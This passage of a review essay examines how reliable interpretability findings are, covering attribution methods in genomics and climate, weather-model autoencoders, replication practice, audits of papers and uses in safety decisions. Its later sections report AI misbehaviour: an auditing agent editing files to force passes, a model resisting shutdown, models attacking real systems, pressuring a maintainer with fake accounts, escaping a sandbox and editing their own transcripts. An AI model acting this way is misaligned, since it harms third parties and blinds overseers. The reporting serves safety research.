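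The researchers then tested whether the methods could find the binding sites. In each sequence, they took the stretch with the highest total score, made it as long as the real motif, and measured how much of the known site it covered. The known sites came from a database called UniBind, which combines laboratory data with computer models of motifs, so they are good estimates rather than certainties. These are the results for Nucleotide Transformer v3:

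| Protein | Why the researchers chose it | Overlap with the known site |
|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Long, clear motif | Median above 0.5 for every method |
| MAX | Expected to be easy | Medians mostly 0.2–0.4 |
| GATA1 | Short, variable motif | Medians mostly 0.2–0.4, near zero for the categorical Jacobian |
| SP1 | Binds in regions rich in G and C | Close to zero for most sequences |
| TBP | Binds in regions rich in A and T | Close to zero for most sequences |

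MAX may never have been an easy case, because its core motif, CACGTG, has only six letters. Even for the hard proteins, a researcher could find a few sequences where the highest scores fall on the right site, and a paper that showed only those would look convincing.

The failures on SP1 and TBP may come from the models rather than the methods. Nucleotide Transformer v3 predicted SP1 binding with 87% accuracy, but it could have done so largely by measuring how much G and C a sequence contains. In that case, no single site would matter much to the prediction. Another test fits this explanation. When the researchers masked letters in order of importance, the predictions for SP1 and TBP barely fell, whichever method had ranked the letters. A map that misses the binding site could therefore be a faithful explanation of a model that doesn't rely on it. Such a map still wouldn't show where SP1 binds,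 but a better attribution method wouldn't fix that.

### Methods that answer different questions

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found similar conflicts outside genomics. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. A biologist who uses only one method cannot notice such disagreements.

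They then compared six methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For news articles, they looked at each method's top 11 words. Most pairs of methods ranked the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. The results for photographs depended on what the methods scored. LIME and KernelSHAP, which divides credit among inputs using a rule from game theory, scored whole patches and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

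In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many of these conflicts are not real contradictions, because the methods compute different quantities. For example, if a model outputs $3a+b$ and the input is $a=0.1$ and $b=2$, there are two correct ways to rank the inputs. Ranking by *gradient*, which is how fast the output changes with each input, puts $a$ first, because the gradient is 3 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. Ranking by contribution to the output puts $b$ first, because $b$ contributes 2 and $a$ contributes only 0.3.

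The results on defendants fit this argument. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. These last two methods estimate contributions, and both disagreed strongly with the first two. The argument also applies to the genomics experiment, since the categorical Jacobian measures links between positions while the other four methods explain the prediction. It helps readers less when a paper presents one heat map of "importance" without identifying the quantity shown.

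### A climate problem with a known answer

Nobody knows the true contribution of each letter of DNA to a genomic model's output. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, therefore invented a climate problem in which they did know the contributions. They generated a million artificial maps of sea-surface temperature, each with 458 points that varied together as they do in real observations. The quantity to predict was a sum of separate contributions:

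$$F(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{458} C_i(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is how far the temperature at point $i$ is from its average, and each point has its own bent line $C_i$. Because $C_i(0)=0$, point $i$ contributes exactly $C_i(x_i)$ compared with an ocean at its average temperatures.

Researchers trained a network that explained over 99% of the variation on new maps, then compared several attribution methods with the true contributions. On average, the gradient and SmoothGrad had almost no correlation with the true contributions. Both measure sensitivity, so this doesn't make them wrong, but a climate scientist who read them as contributions would be badly misled. Four other methods, including integrated gradients, had an average correlation of about 0.8. Two of these four are mathematically equivalent in this kind of network and the others are closely related, so their results are not independent confirmations.

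The benchmark can also separate a model's errors from those of the explanation method. Mamalakis and colleagues fitted a linear model to the same data, and it explained only 65% of the variation. Maps made by multiplying the gradient by the input had an average correlation of only about 0.55 with the truth. This method gives a linear model's contributions exactly, so the whole shortfall came from the model. The genomics experiment couldn't separate these two kinds of error for SP1.

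The climate problem is easier than most real ones because each point has its own separate effect, whereas in the real ocean the effect of a warm Pacific may depend on conditions elsewhere. Failure on this benchmark is a reason to doubt a method, but a good score is weaker evidence that the method works. The same team built a second benchmark, for convolutional networks, using pictures of circles and squares, in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022). The first dataset is public, but it is unclear whether anyone outside the team has repeated the comparison.

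### Gene networks read from attention

Other researchers look for biology inside the model. scGPT and Geneformer are transformers trained on gene activity in millions of single cells. Their developers proposed using attention to identify which genes regulate which others. The debate about attention among language researchers was a good reason to doubt this. Kendiukhov (2026) cites that debate in an independent test, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*.

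Kendiukhov compared the models with laboratory data. In the main dataset, biologists had used the gene-editing technology CRISPR to turn down about 2,000 genes one at a time and recorded which other genes changed. Kendiukhov tried to predict those changes and measured success by AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance:

| Basis for the prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention | 0.704 |
| Correlation between the two genes' activity | 0.703 |
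| How much the other gene varies between cells | 0.881 |

The third row uses no information about which gene the biologists turned down. Genes that vary a lot probably change easily whichever gene is turned down, so good predictions on this test don't show that a method has found regulation. Adding attention to a predictor that already had each gene's average, variability and detection rate lowered its AUROC by 0.0004.

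Attention matched a database of known regulatory links better than chance, but about three quarters of this advantage disappeared when Kendiukhov controlled for how active the genes were. Ablating the 50 attention heads that best matched the database had no significant effect on the predictions, while ablating 20 random heads lowered the AUROC by 0.007. In a second cell type, attention scored higher than correlation (0.748 versus 0.658) but still lower than variability (0.866).

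### Storms inside GraphCast

Most interpretability research on AI weather models doesn't examine their internal values, according to *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026). MacMillan and Ouellette examined those of GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps, in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025). They trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 latents on a middle layer. One latent tracked tropical cyclones, and a probe using only that latent had an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron.

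They then changed the latent's strength while GraphCast forecast Hurricane Ida. Raising it strengthened the storm and lowering it weakened the storm. They also checked whether the altered storms obeyed physics. Around the eye of a cyclone, the inward force from the pressure difference should roughly balance two outward forces, one from the air's circular motion and one from the Earth's rotation:

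$$g\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{v^2}{r}+fv$$

Here $g$ is gravity, $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ is the distance from the eye, $v$ is the wind speed around it, and $f$ depends on latitude. The balance held for moderate changes, but the largest increase produced an unphysical storm.

This is good evidence that the altered forecasts were realistic. It is weaker evidence that the latent represents a cyclone because, as MacMillan and Ouellette mention, GraphCast's later layers might restore the balance after many kinds of disturbance.

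MacMillan and Ouellette also trained an autoencoder on an untrained GraphCast. This autoencoder's latents still followed daily and seasonal cycles, because the weather data follow them, but its strongest latents mostly marked fixed regions of the globe. The two researchers thank Elana Simon for suggesting the comparison. Simon had co-written *InterPLM* (2024), which used sparse autoencoders on a protein model, so in this case a useful control spread from biology to weather research.

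In November 2026, an outside team ran further tests in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (Gu and Last, 2026). They studied two latents in seven storms that strengthened rapidly, one associated with convection (rising air) and the other with low-level vorticity (spin). They reused the original autoencoder, so their results are open to the doubts Korznikov and colleagues raised about autoencoders in general.

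Returning each latent to its normal level for calm weather reduced the forecast fall in the storms' central pressure by a median of 2.5 hectopascals (hPa) for convection latents and 3.0 hPa for vorticity latents. Doing the same to control latents had an effect of less than 0.1 hPa, but this control is weak because there was little activity to remove. The control latents were active about as often worldwide as the convection latents, but inside the storm they reached only about 2% of the convection latents' level.

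GraphCast tends to make such storms too weak, so Gu and Last also tried strengthening the latents. Amplifying the convection latent reduced the pressure error by a median of 51%, but only when they picked the best amplification for each storm afterwards. A forecaster would have to choose it in advance. When they chose it using the other six storms, the median errors were:

| Forecast | Median pressure error (hPa) |
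|---|---|
| Unmodified GraphCast | 6.4–6.5 |
| Convection latent amplified | 7.4 |
| Vorticity latent amplified | 2.5 |
| GraphCast plus its average error on the other six storms | 2.3 |

The convection gain disappeared. The vorticity gain remained, but the simple statistical correction did slightly better. All these errors are measured against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on which GraphCast was trained. ERA5 makes the storms too shallow by more than 40 hPa, so an improvement of a few hPa against it is little evidence of a better forecast of the real storm. Gu and Last report all of this, but their abstract gives only the 51% figure.

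In the original study, MacMillan and Ouellette had found latents tied to fixed points on GraphCast's internal mesh, regardless of the weather. They called these latents spurious but didn't know whether they harmed the forecasts. Gu and Last followed this up and found that ablating one of them raised the error in a standard measure of the mid-level atmosphere by 19% after 48 hours, so GraphCast can depend on a latent that means nothing to a meteorologist. Many of the others mattered less.

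### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Planetary motion is a cleaner test because physicists know the law behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated solar systems that obeyed Newton's laws. It predicted the planets' positions accurately. They then trained it on a few examples to output the gravitational force on a planet. It did poorly, and the formulas that best matched its answers did not resemble Newton's law and changed with the sample of solar systems. They concluded that the model had learned separate rules of thumb instead of one law.

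In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), an outside team, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, re-examined the model that Vafa and colleagues had released. The original team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token, so the model began training with no information about which intervals were close together. A probe on the trained model's embeddings explained 86% of the variation in the coordinates. Liu and colleagues argue that this is too imprecise to calculate the distances that any law of gravity requires.

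They then trained new transformers on simpler orbits, using ordinary numbers instead of tokens and adding noise during training. Models given a long history of positions learned to fit ellipses, as Johannes Kepler had done, while models given only the most recent positions developed representations of Newtonian forces.

The new results show that the original finding, though still true of the released model, doesn't hold for transformers in general. But they don't show that a transformer will discover Newton's law unaided, because limiting the model's history builds in the fact that, over a short time step, a planet's next position depends only on its last two positions.

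It is unclear whether anyone outside the original teams has retested the findings of several other studies. *Physics Steering* (2025) compares two kinds of simulation in the physics model Walrus and injects the difference to change the model's output. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) uses a new kind of autoencoder to look for climate features in weather models. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) uses autoencoders with the same dimensions as those in *InterPLM*, but that alone doesn't make it a retest. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026) lists related work in astronomy, nuclear physics and particle physics.

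### Ground truth from outside the network

Researchers studying language models usually have no independent way to check whether an explanation is correct, except in small networks built or trained for the purpose. Natural scientists often do, and with a simulator they can set the correct explanation before training begins. A biologist could plant a motif in random DNA, train a model to detect it, and see whether an attribution method finds it. But planted patterns are usually simpler than natural ones, so a method may pass this test and fail on a real genome.

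Physical laws provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's label for a latent. This check needs a baseline too because, as MacMillan and Ouellette note, even the real weather data in ERA5 depart slightly from the expected balance between pressure and gravity. Comparing changes to the cyclone latent with random changes of equal size would show whether the physical balance is specific to that latent or whether GraphCast restores it after any moderate disturbance.

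Laboratory experiments test the claim about nature directly. Zhou, Huang and Li recommend choosing targets at random from the whole range of attribution scores and registering the choice before the experiment. Biologists who test only the highest-scoring sites will not find the ones the method missed. Even a successful experiment doesn't show that the model uses the site. SP1 might bind where a map shows a peak while the model bases its prediction on the amount of G and C. To rule this out, researchers would also have to change the site in the model's input without changing the overall composition, and see whether the prediction falls.

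## Who repeats the work, and what audits of papers have found

Most published retests of interpretability claims appear inside papers that also propose something new. The team that reconciled the two explanations of the card-shuffling network also proposed its own, and the team that ran the best-controlled test of language neurons also proposed a rival way of finding them. Conferences reward novelty, so including a replication in a paper with a new proposal is probably the surest way to publish it.

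Rivals make good testers because they have a reason to look for weaknesses. But they choose which claims to test, and rivals who find that the older method works as well as their own may have nothing to publish. A successful replication also tends to appear as one row in a table of baselines, where someone searching for the original claim is unlikely to find it.

Reimplementing another team's experiment from scratch can expose bugs that rerunning the original code would repeat, but it takes much longer and earns little credit. Miller and colleagues reimplemented earlier circuit studies largely because they needed the code for a software library they were building.

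### Forums, challenges and fellowships

Replications appear much faster on forums and social media. After researchers reported that training a model on insecure code could make it misbehave in unrelated ways, someone repeated the experiment without one suspicious type of example and got the same behaviour, but recorded the result only in a Twitter comment. Lan and colleagues point out that such comments get buried in chat servers or vanish when someone deletes a thread, so newcomers never learn what experienced researchers know. They also argue that checking small parts of other people's papers brings little prestige.

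Forum posts also let people raise doubts that nobody can check. The LessWrong user zroe1 reported that several well-received AI safety papers were hard to replicate, and that one was "mostly false" and had good statistics only because of a very specific evaluation set-up. zroe1 didn't name the paper, so its authors couldn't reply. One commenter offered $250 for a good-faith attempt to replicate it and another $250 if the paper failed, so a failed replication would pay twice as much as a successful one.

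The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which Pineau and colleagues helped to run, is more neutral. Participants, many of them students, choose a published paper and report whether its main claims hold, whatever the answer. They get experience and sometimes a publication. They probably favour papers with public code and modest computing needs, so the papers most in need of checking may get the least attention. Workshops offer another outlet. In 2025, BlackboxNLP held a shared task in which teams competed to find circuits and variables in the same models. Such competitions make methods easier to compare, but they reward high scores rather than checks of published explanations.

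Second Look Research, a group dedicated to replicating AI safety research, ran a replication fellowship in the summer of 2026. The fellows had problems with incomplete code and with settings that differed from those in the papers, and writing up a result could take longer than the engineering. The group now plans to rerun finished replications when new models come out, mostly for under $5,000 each. This plan suits experiments on how a model behaves, which need little more than access to the model, better than it suits work on circuits, where researchers need the new model's weights and have to search for the circuit again.

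### Why nobody knows the replication rate

No one seems to have measured how often interpretability findings replicate. Researchers would have to choose papers without regard to whether they looked doubtful, and decide in advance what counted as a successful replication. Psychologists did something close to this in 2015, when they repeated 100 studies from three journals. About 36% of the replications gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals.

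The known retests in interpretability can't establish a replication rate, because researchers chose claims that were famous or that they doubted. Famous claims may be more reliable than average and doubted ones less so, and nobody knows which effect is larger. It is also unclear whether to count papers or claims. Of the three main claims in the H-Neurons paper, one replicated, one did not, and one remains untested. Counting papers would reduce these results to a single success or failure, while counting claims would give the most weight to papers that made the most claims.

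Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, came closest to counting how many claims replicate. For 186 claims from 50 papers, they looked for replications in later papers, complaints on code repositories, forum posts and authors' retrospectives. They coded each claim as replicated, partly replicated, failed or without evidence. They don't report a replication rate among their key findings, and the relevant tables are disabled in their analysis script. Any rate calculated from these codes would cover only the claims that someone had chosen to retest.

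A proper estimate of the replication rate would be affordable. zroe1 guesses that a junior researcher could check a paper in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small team could check most important safety papers for about $200,000 a year. At 25 hours each, checking 100 randomly chosen papers would take 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work, and would measure the rate to within about 10 percentage points. Papers that require new sparse autoencoders or have missing code would probably take longer than zroe1 guesses, but even if every paper took three times as long, four people could finish in about a year.

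### Audits of what papers claim

Several teams have audited how papers present their evidence, which is easier to measure. Two of these audits concern causal claims. An experiment supports a causal claim only if certain conditions, called *identification assumptions*, hold. One such assumption in activation patching is that the patch doesn't work through a pathway that is normally dormant in the model, but Makelov and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail.

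Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five papers used a test score, such as faithfulness, to support a causal claim without explaining what else had to be true for the claim to hold, and three did this in part. The other two, both critiques of methods, kept test scores separate from causal claims.

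Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts are weak evidence about the whole field, as they acknowledge. Some of the coding is also doubtful. They list the original paper on the indirect-object circuit as having no test that could have counted against its claims. But that paper included a completeness test, which checked whether the circuit includes every relevant pathway, one of the assumptions Lin and Liu name, and it reported a poor result. They also describe the researchers as patching ten attention heads, when the circuit has 26.

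Two people then coded 30 papers independently, seeing only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. The table shows how often they agreed, along with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

| What the coders judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the abstract makes a causal claim | 80% | 0.56 |
| How far the paper states its assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
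| Whether it reports a test that could refute the claim | 77% | 0.52 |
| Whether it uses a test score in place of assumptions | 77% | 0.43 |

Neither coder found a dedicated section on assumptions in any of the 30 papers, but they read abstracts, which wouldn't show whether a paper had one. Either 19 or 26 of the papers used a test score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement about assumptions strengthens their case because clearly stated assumptions would be easy to recognise, which would be a good argument if the coders had read the full papers.

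Such sections are probably rare because interpretability has no custom of writing them, so a missing heading is weak evidence that the researchers ignored the problem. The more important finding is that papers substitute test scores for assumptions, and the full-text reading of ten papers supports this better than the larger set does.

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of claims with the methods behind them. They used a three-rung ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which they illustrate with a model that refuses some requests:

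1. *Association*: a probe can predict from internal values whether the model will refuse.
2. *Intervention*: changing those values changes how often it refuses.
3. *Counterfactual*: on a particular prompt where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse.

They placed words such as "encodes" and "stores" on the third rung, along with "the circuit", which suggests there is only one. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%) used wording from a higher rung than the method's. Reclassifying 12 claims that relied only on conventional phrases lowered the figure to 47%.

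The true uncertainty is wider than 47% to 54%. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main coding with human oversight. When seven language models coded the same claims from fixed instructions, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. Joshi and colleagues also treat "encodes" inconsistently. Their coding rules put it on the third rung, but their checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. A probing paper could therefore follow the checklist and still count as overstated in the audit.

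Most of the gaps (76 of 99) were only one rung, typically a patching result described in third-rung language. This gap matters less in neural network research than in medicine, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one internal value changed, while a doctor can't go back and give the same patient a different treatment. Wording that suggests a circuit is unique is a more serious problem, because no single rerun can rule out another circuit.

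Joshi and colleagues warn against using their figure as evidence that the findings are unreliable. One paper they used to calibrate the coding claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm. They thought its methods did not justify so strong a claim, but several groups had replicated its results.

### Audits that run the code

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, a set of AI agents that read about experiments and rerun them. One agent repeats the work from the plan and code without seeing the report, and another compares the results. Other agents check whether the conclusions match the evidence and whether at least one example works on a new model or new data.

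They tested it on 30 pieces of mechanistic interpretability research. An AI agent produced 20 of these, ten replicating known results and ten answering open questions. The other ten were human-written code repositories, including those for the fact-editing method ROME and for universal neurons in GPT-2. Three of the researchers applied the same checklists by hand, with one person judging each piece.

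MechEvalAgent agreed with the human judges more than 80% of the time. It caught 67 of the 87 problems they found and reported 51 others. Two restricted versions, one that read only the final report and one that could read the code but not run it, agreed with the judges only about 45% of the time on average. In one case, MechEvalAgent caught a problem that the human judge missed. An AI researcher had reported a correlation of 0.66 after testing only the first 20 examples, while the full set gave 0.72. In a human-written repository on removing concepts from a model, MechEvalAgent found no code for two of the paper's experiments.

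The 51 extra problems are harder to interpret. The human judges rated MechEvalAgent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, so they seem to have accepted most of the problems. But they rated only one of its three runs, and a piece of work failed an item if any of the three flagged it. Averages in the appendix also imply about 137 extra problems across the 30 pieces, presumably because they were counted differently.

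Over 90% of the pieces had at least one reproducibility failure, but this doesn't mean that over 90% of the findings failed to replicate. The checklist counts repeated code and missing software packages as failures, and two thirds of the sample was AI-written. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this. The team then restricted its file access.

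AI agents can also attempt the replication themselves. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave their system the central claims of 16 recent interpretability papers, without access to the papers or their code, and had it design and run its own tests. Three human experts scored the work at 87% for its use of data, 83% for experimental design, 92% for execution and 87% for analysis. Claude Code, a general coding agent, scored roughly 9 to 13 points lower. In one steering test, Claude Code replaced the required method and used a fixed steering strength, while Mechanist tuned the strength on separate data.

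These scores measure how well the systems did the experiments, not how many of the 16 claims held. A careful experiment that contradicted the original paper could still score well if the system plausibly explained the difference. The study suggests that AI agents could make replication much cheaper, but it doesn't provide a replication rate.

### Agents that already know the answer

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* examines the problem that blocking a model's access to a paper doesn't remove what the model learned about it in training. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component did. GPT-5 then matched the agent's descriptions with the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of experimental results to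 read once.

When the researchers asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit, it listed particular heads and their roles without running anything. During the experiments, it hadn't mentioned recognising the task and had mostly used its own terms. It also made mistakes, so an imperfect answer didn't show that it had worked from the evidence alone. It didn't claim to know another circuit, but it guessed a general procedure close to the published one.

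Haklay and colleagues mixed shuffled results into the real ones to test whether Claude was using the evidence. Claude's accuracy fell substantially once more than about 70% of the mixture was shuffled, so memory alone can't explain its performance. With less shuffling, its accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because it recovered the pattern from the remaining real results or filled it in from memory.

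Renumbering the attention heads would be a simple further check. Heads within a layer can swap places without changing what the model computes, so an agent that relied on memorised head numbers would give wrong answers. This wouldn't catch an agent that remembered only the general procedure. Testing agents on circuits that no one has published an explanation of would be better still.

The published answers can also be wrong. Tigges and colleagues labelled one head in Pythia 160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the paper.

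Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a score that doesn't use published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. The published groupings scored better than random ones on all five tasks tested. The score shows whether heads belong together, but not whether the description of what they do is right.

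### Proposed remedies

Lan and colleagues propose *continuous reviewing*, in which researchers attach replications, failed attempts and criticism to a claim at any time after publication. Their proposed platform would track which claims depend on others and alert followers when a claim loses support. Reviewers would build a public portfolio of their work, as programmers do on GitHub.

This would solve the problem of finding scattered comments. It may do less about the shortage of people to write them, because a portfolio helps a researcher's career only if employers value it. Lan and colleagues note that people already review work on LessWrong without career rewards, but at the time of writing they had not yet recruited users for their own platform.

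Teams can more easily adopt the practice of stating causal assumptions, since each can do it alone. Lin and Liu want papers to number their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. Joshi and colleagues' checklist also includes stating which models, tasks and languages a claim covers. Lin and Liu accept that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate and want reviewers to look for substance. Disagreements among their coders suggest that reviewers would need clearer rules for judging substance.

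Preregistration is meant to stop researchers from choosing their method after seeing the results. Mahale's preregistered grid of circuit analyses shows that it is practical for a large interpretability study. But it is less convincing for public models than for clinical trials, because anyone can run an experiment on GPT-2 before registering the plan without anyone else knowing. It would be more convincing if the plan covered models or seeds that didn't yet exist. Preregistration can't fix a badly chosen measure, but it does make the choice visible.

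Shared benchmarks make it harder for each team to pick a flattering test. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, uses common tasks and models to compare methods for finding circuits and for locating particular variables. In its first results, sparse autoencoder latents were no better than ordinary neurons for locating variables. A comparison like this is much easier to trust when different people designed the test and the winning method.

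The main objection is that an early standard can make a bad measure permanent, because once researchers have tuned their methods to a score, replacing it makes years of results hard to compare. MIB includes the indirect-object task, and Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores on that task changed greatly depending on which ablation was used. If every team uses the same ablation, their scores will be comparable even if it is a poor choice.

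Lan and colleagues respond that standards should be minimal and open to revision, and that researchers should test them in practice before anyone relies on them. SAEBench shows why that testing matters, since researchers were already using it when Chanin's audit found two of its tests unreliable.

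## Whether the evidence can support safety decisions

How reliable an interpretability result has to be depends on what people will do with it. An auditor who follows up a misleading sparse-autoencoder latent wastes an afternoon, but a company that releases a dangerous model because its probes detected no problem could do enormous harm. Developers, investigators and regulators might use such results in at least five kinds of decision.

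| Decision | Most costly mistake | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a lead to investigate | Overlooking a real problem | Following these leads finds more problems than searching without them |
| Explaining an incident | Fixing the wrong cause | Changing the supposed cause changes the behaviour, and rival explanations fail the same test |
| Monitoring a deployed model | Missing rare harm, or raising so many false alarms that people ignore them | Low error rates on new, realistic cases |
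| Clearing a model for release | Releasing a dangerous model | The method would have found the danger if there were any |
| Filing evidence with a regulator | Certifying an account that another analyst would contradict | Independent analysts reach the same account |

Identifiability matters most for explaining incidents and filing evidence. A lead or an alarm can be useful even when several explanations fit it.

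### Leads for an audit

Researchers can test whether a method finds real problems by planting one in a model. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe the exercise as a test of whether researchers can understand what happens inside a model. Few tests in this field have both a known answer and investigators who don't know it. But the result doesn't show how much examining the weights helped, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

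*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that uses two copies of the model being studied. One copy learns to describe a list of internal values in ordinary English, and the other learns to rebuild the values from the description. On a similar test, a benchmark where AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, agents with these autoencoders did better than the baselines and could succeed without the training data.

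Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions pointed to cases where the model's internal values indicated that it was being tested, although this did not appear in its output. The researchers then checked their case studies in other ways, such as varying the prompts and using other interpretability techniques.

That is a sensible way to treat a lead, because the descriptions are weak evidence on their own. Training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the internal values, not for being true. A forum post called *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the describing model can hallucinate the thinking researchers want to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of the internal values led to a given description. This objection is strong when researchers rely on the text alone, but weaker when a separate experiment confirms the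 description. Outsiders can test the method on popular open models, for which the team released trained autoencoders and code, but they can't repeat the audit of Opus 4.6 because its weights aren't public.

### Explaining an incident

Investigators can sometimes find and test a likely cause of a model's behaviour without looking inside the model. Nanda, Engels and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after they had asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. They tested this explanation by stating in the prompt that shutdown came first, and the model then always complied.

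In 2026, Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and the models were online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for such cases. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. While preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, the company came across transcripts that the scan had missed, and it found a fourth case in them before METR had read anything. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as severe.

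It was harder to establish why the models had done it. According to a list of criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic wrote to Congress that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later walked the letter back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, agreed that the company could have handled this better. In its own assessment, the company judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The two explanations suggest different remedies. Securing the test environment would be enough if the misconfiguration was the whole problem, but if the models were reckless, they might do similar things elsewhere.

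A separate incident occurred in July 2026 while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the test and affected real people, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

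AISI and Anthropic investigated independently and published on the same day. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation and studied the model's actions and written reasoning. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

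Its stated reasons were therefore a poor guide to what caused the attacks, and internal evidence could help most here. If the model's internal values distinguished real targets from simulated ones, researchers could alter that distinction and see whether the attacks stopped. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team put a lot of work into both of the company's assessments, and that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. AISI's simulated replications check the behaviour independently, but an equally independent check on an internal explanation would require access to the model's internal values.

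The investigators of another incident seem to have had no evidence from inside the models. In July, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to edit their own transcripts, and METR judged that they had succeeded in making small changes to about 7% of those it evaluated. The investigators couldn't run the main model to test their explanations, and Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report.

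This is a good argument for recording internal values during high-risk tests, since agents that edit their written record might not be able to edit the internal one. But researchers might not have been able to interpret the recording. Nanda, Engels and colleagues had written seven months earlier that most existing techniques work poorly with large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning, as Henry acknowledges.

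### Monitoring deployed models

A monitor needs a very low rate of false alarms, though it doesn't need to explain how a model works. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations are harmful. A monitor that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 100,000 false alarms for 99 real ones. For half the alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 harmless conversations. This problem is easy to miss when a monitor is scored on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples.

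The test cases also have to resemble the real danger. Nanda, Engels and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail to catch a model that deceived more carefully.

Companies already monitor what models write while reasoning, and this can work. According to Henry, OpenAI concluded that its existing monitor would have caught the agents' activity more than a day before they reached Hugging Face. But the monitor wasn't running at the time, and better interpretability would not have fixed that.

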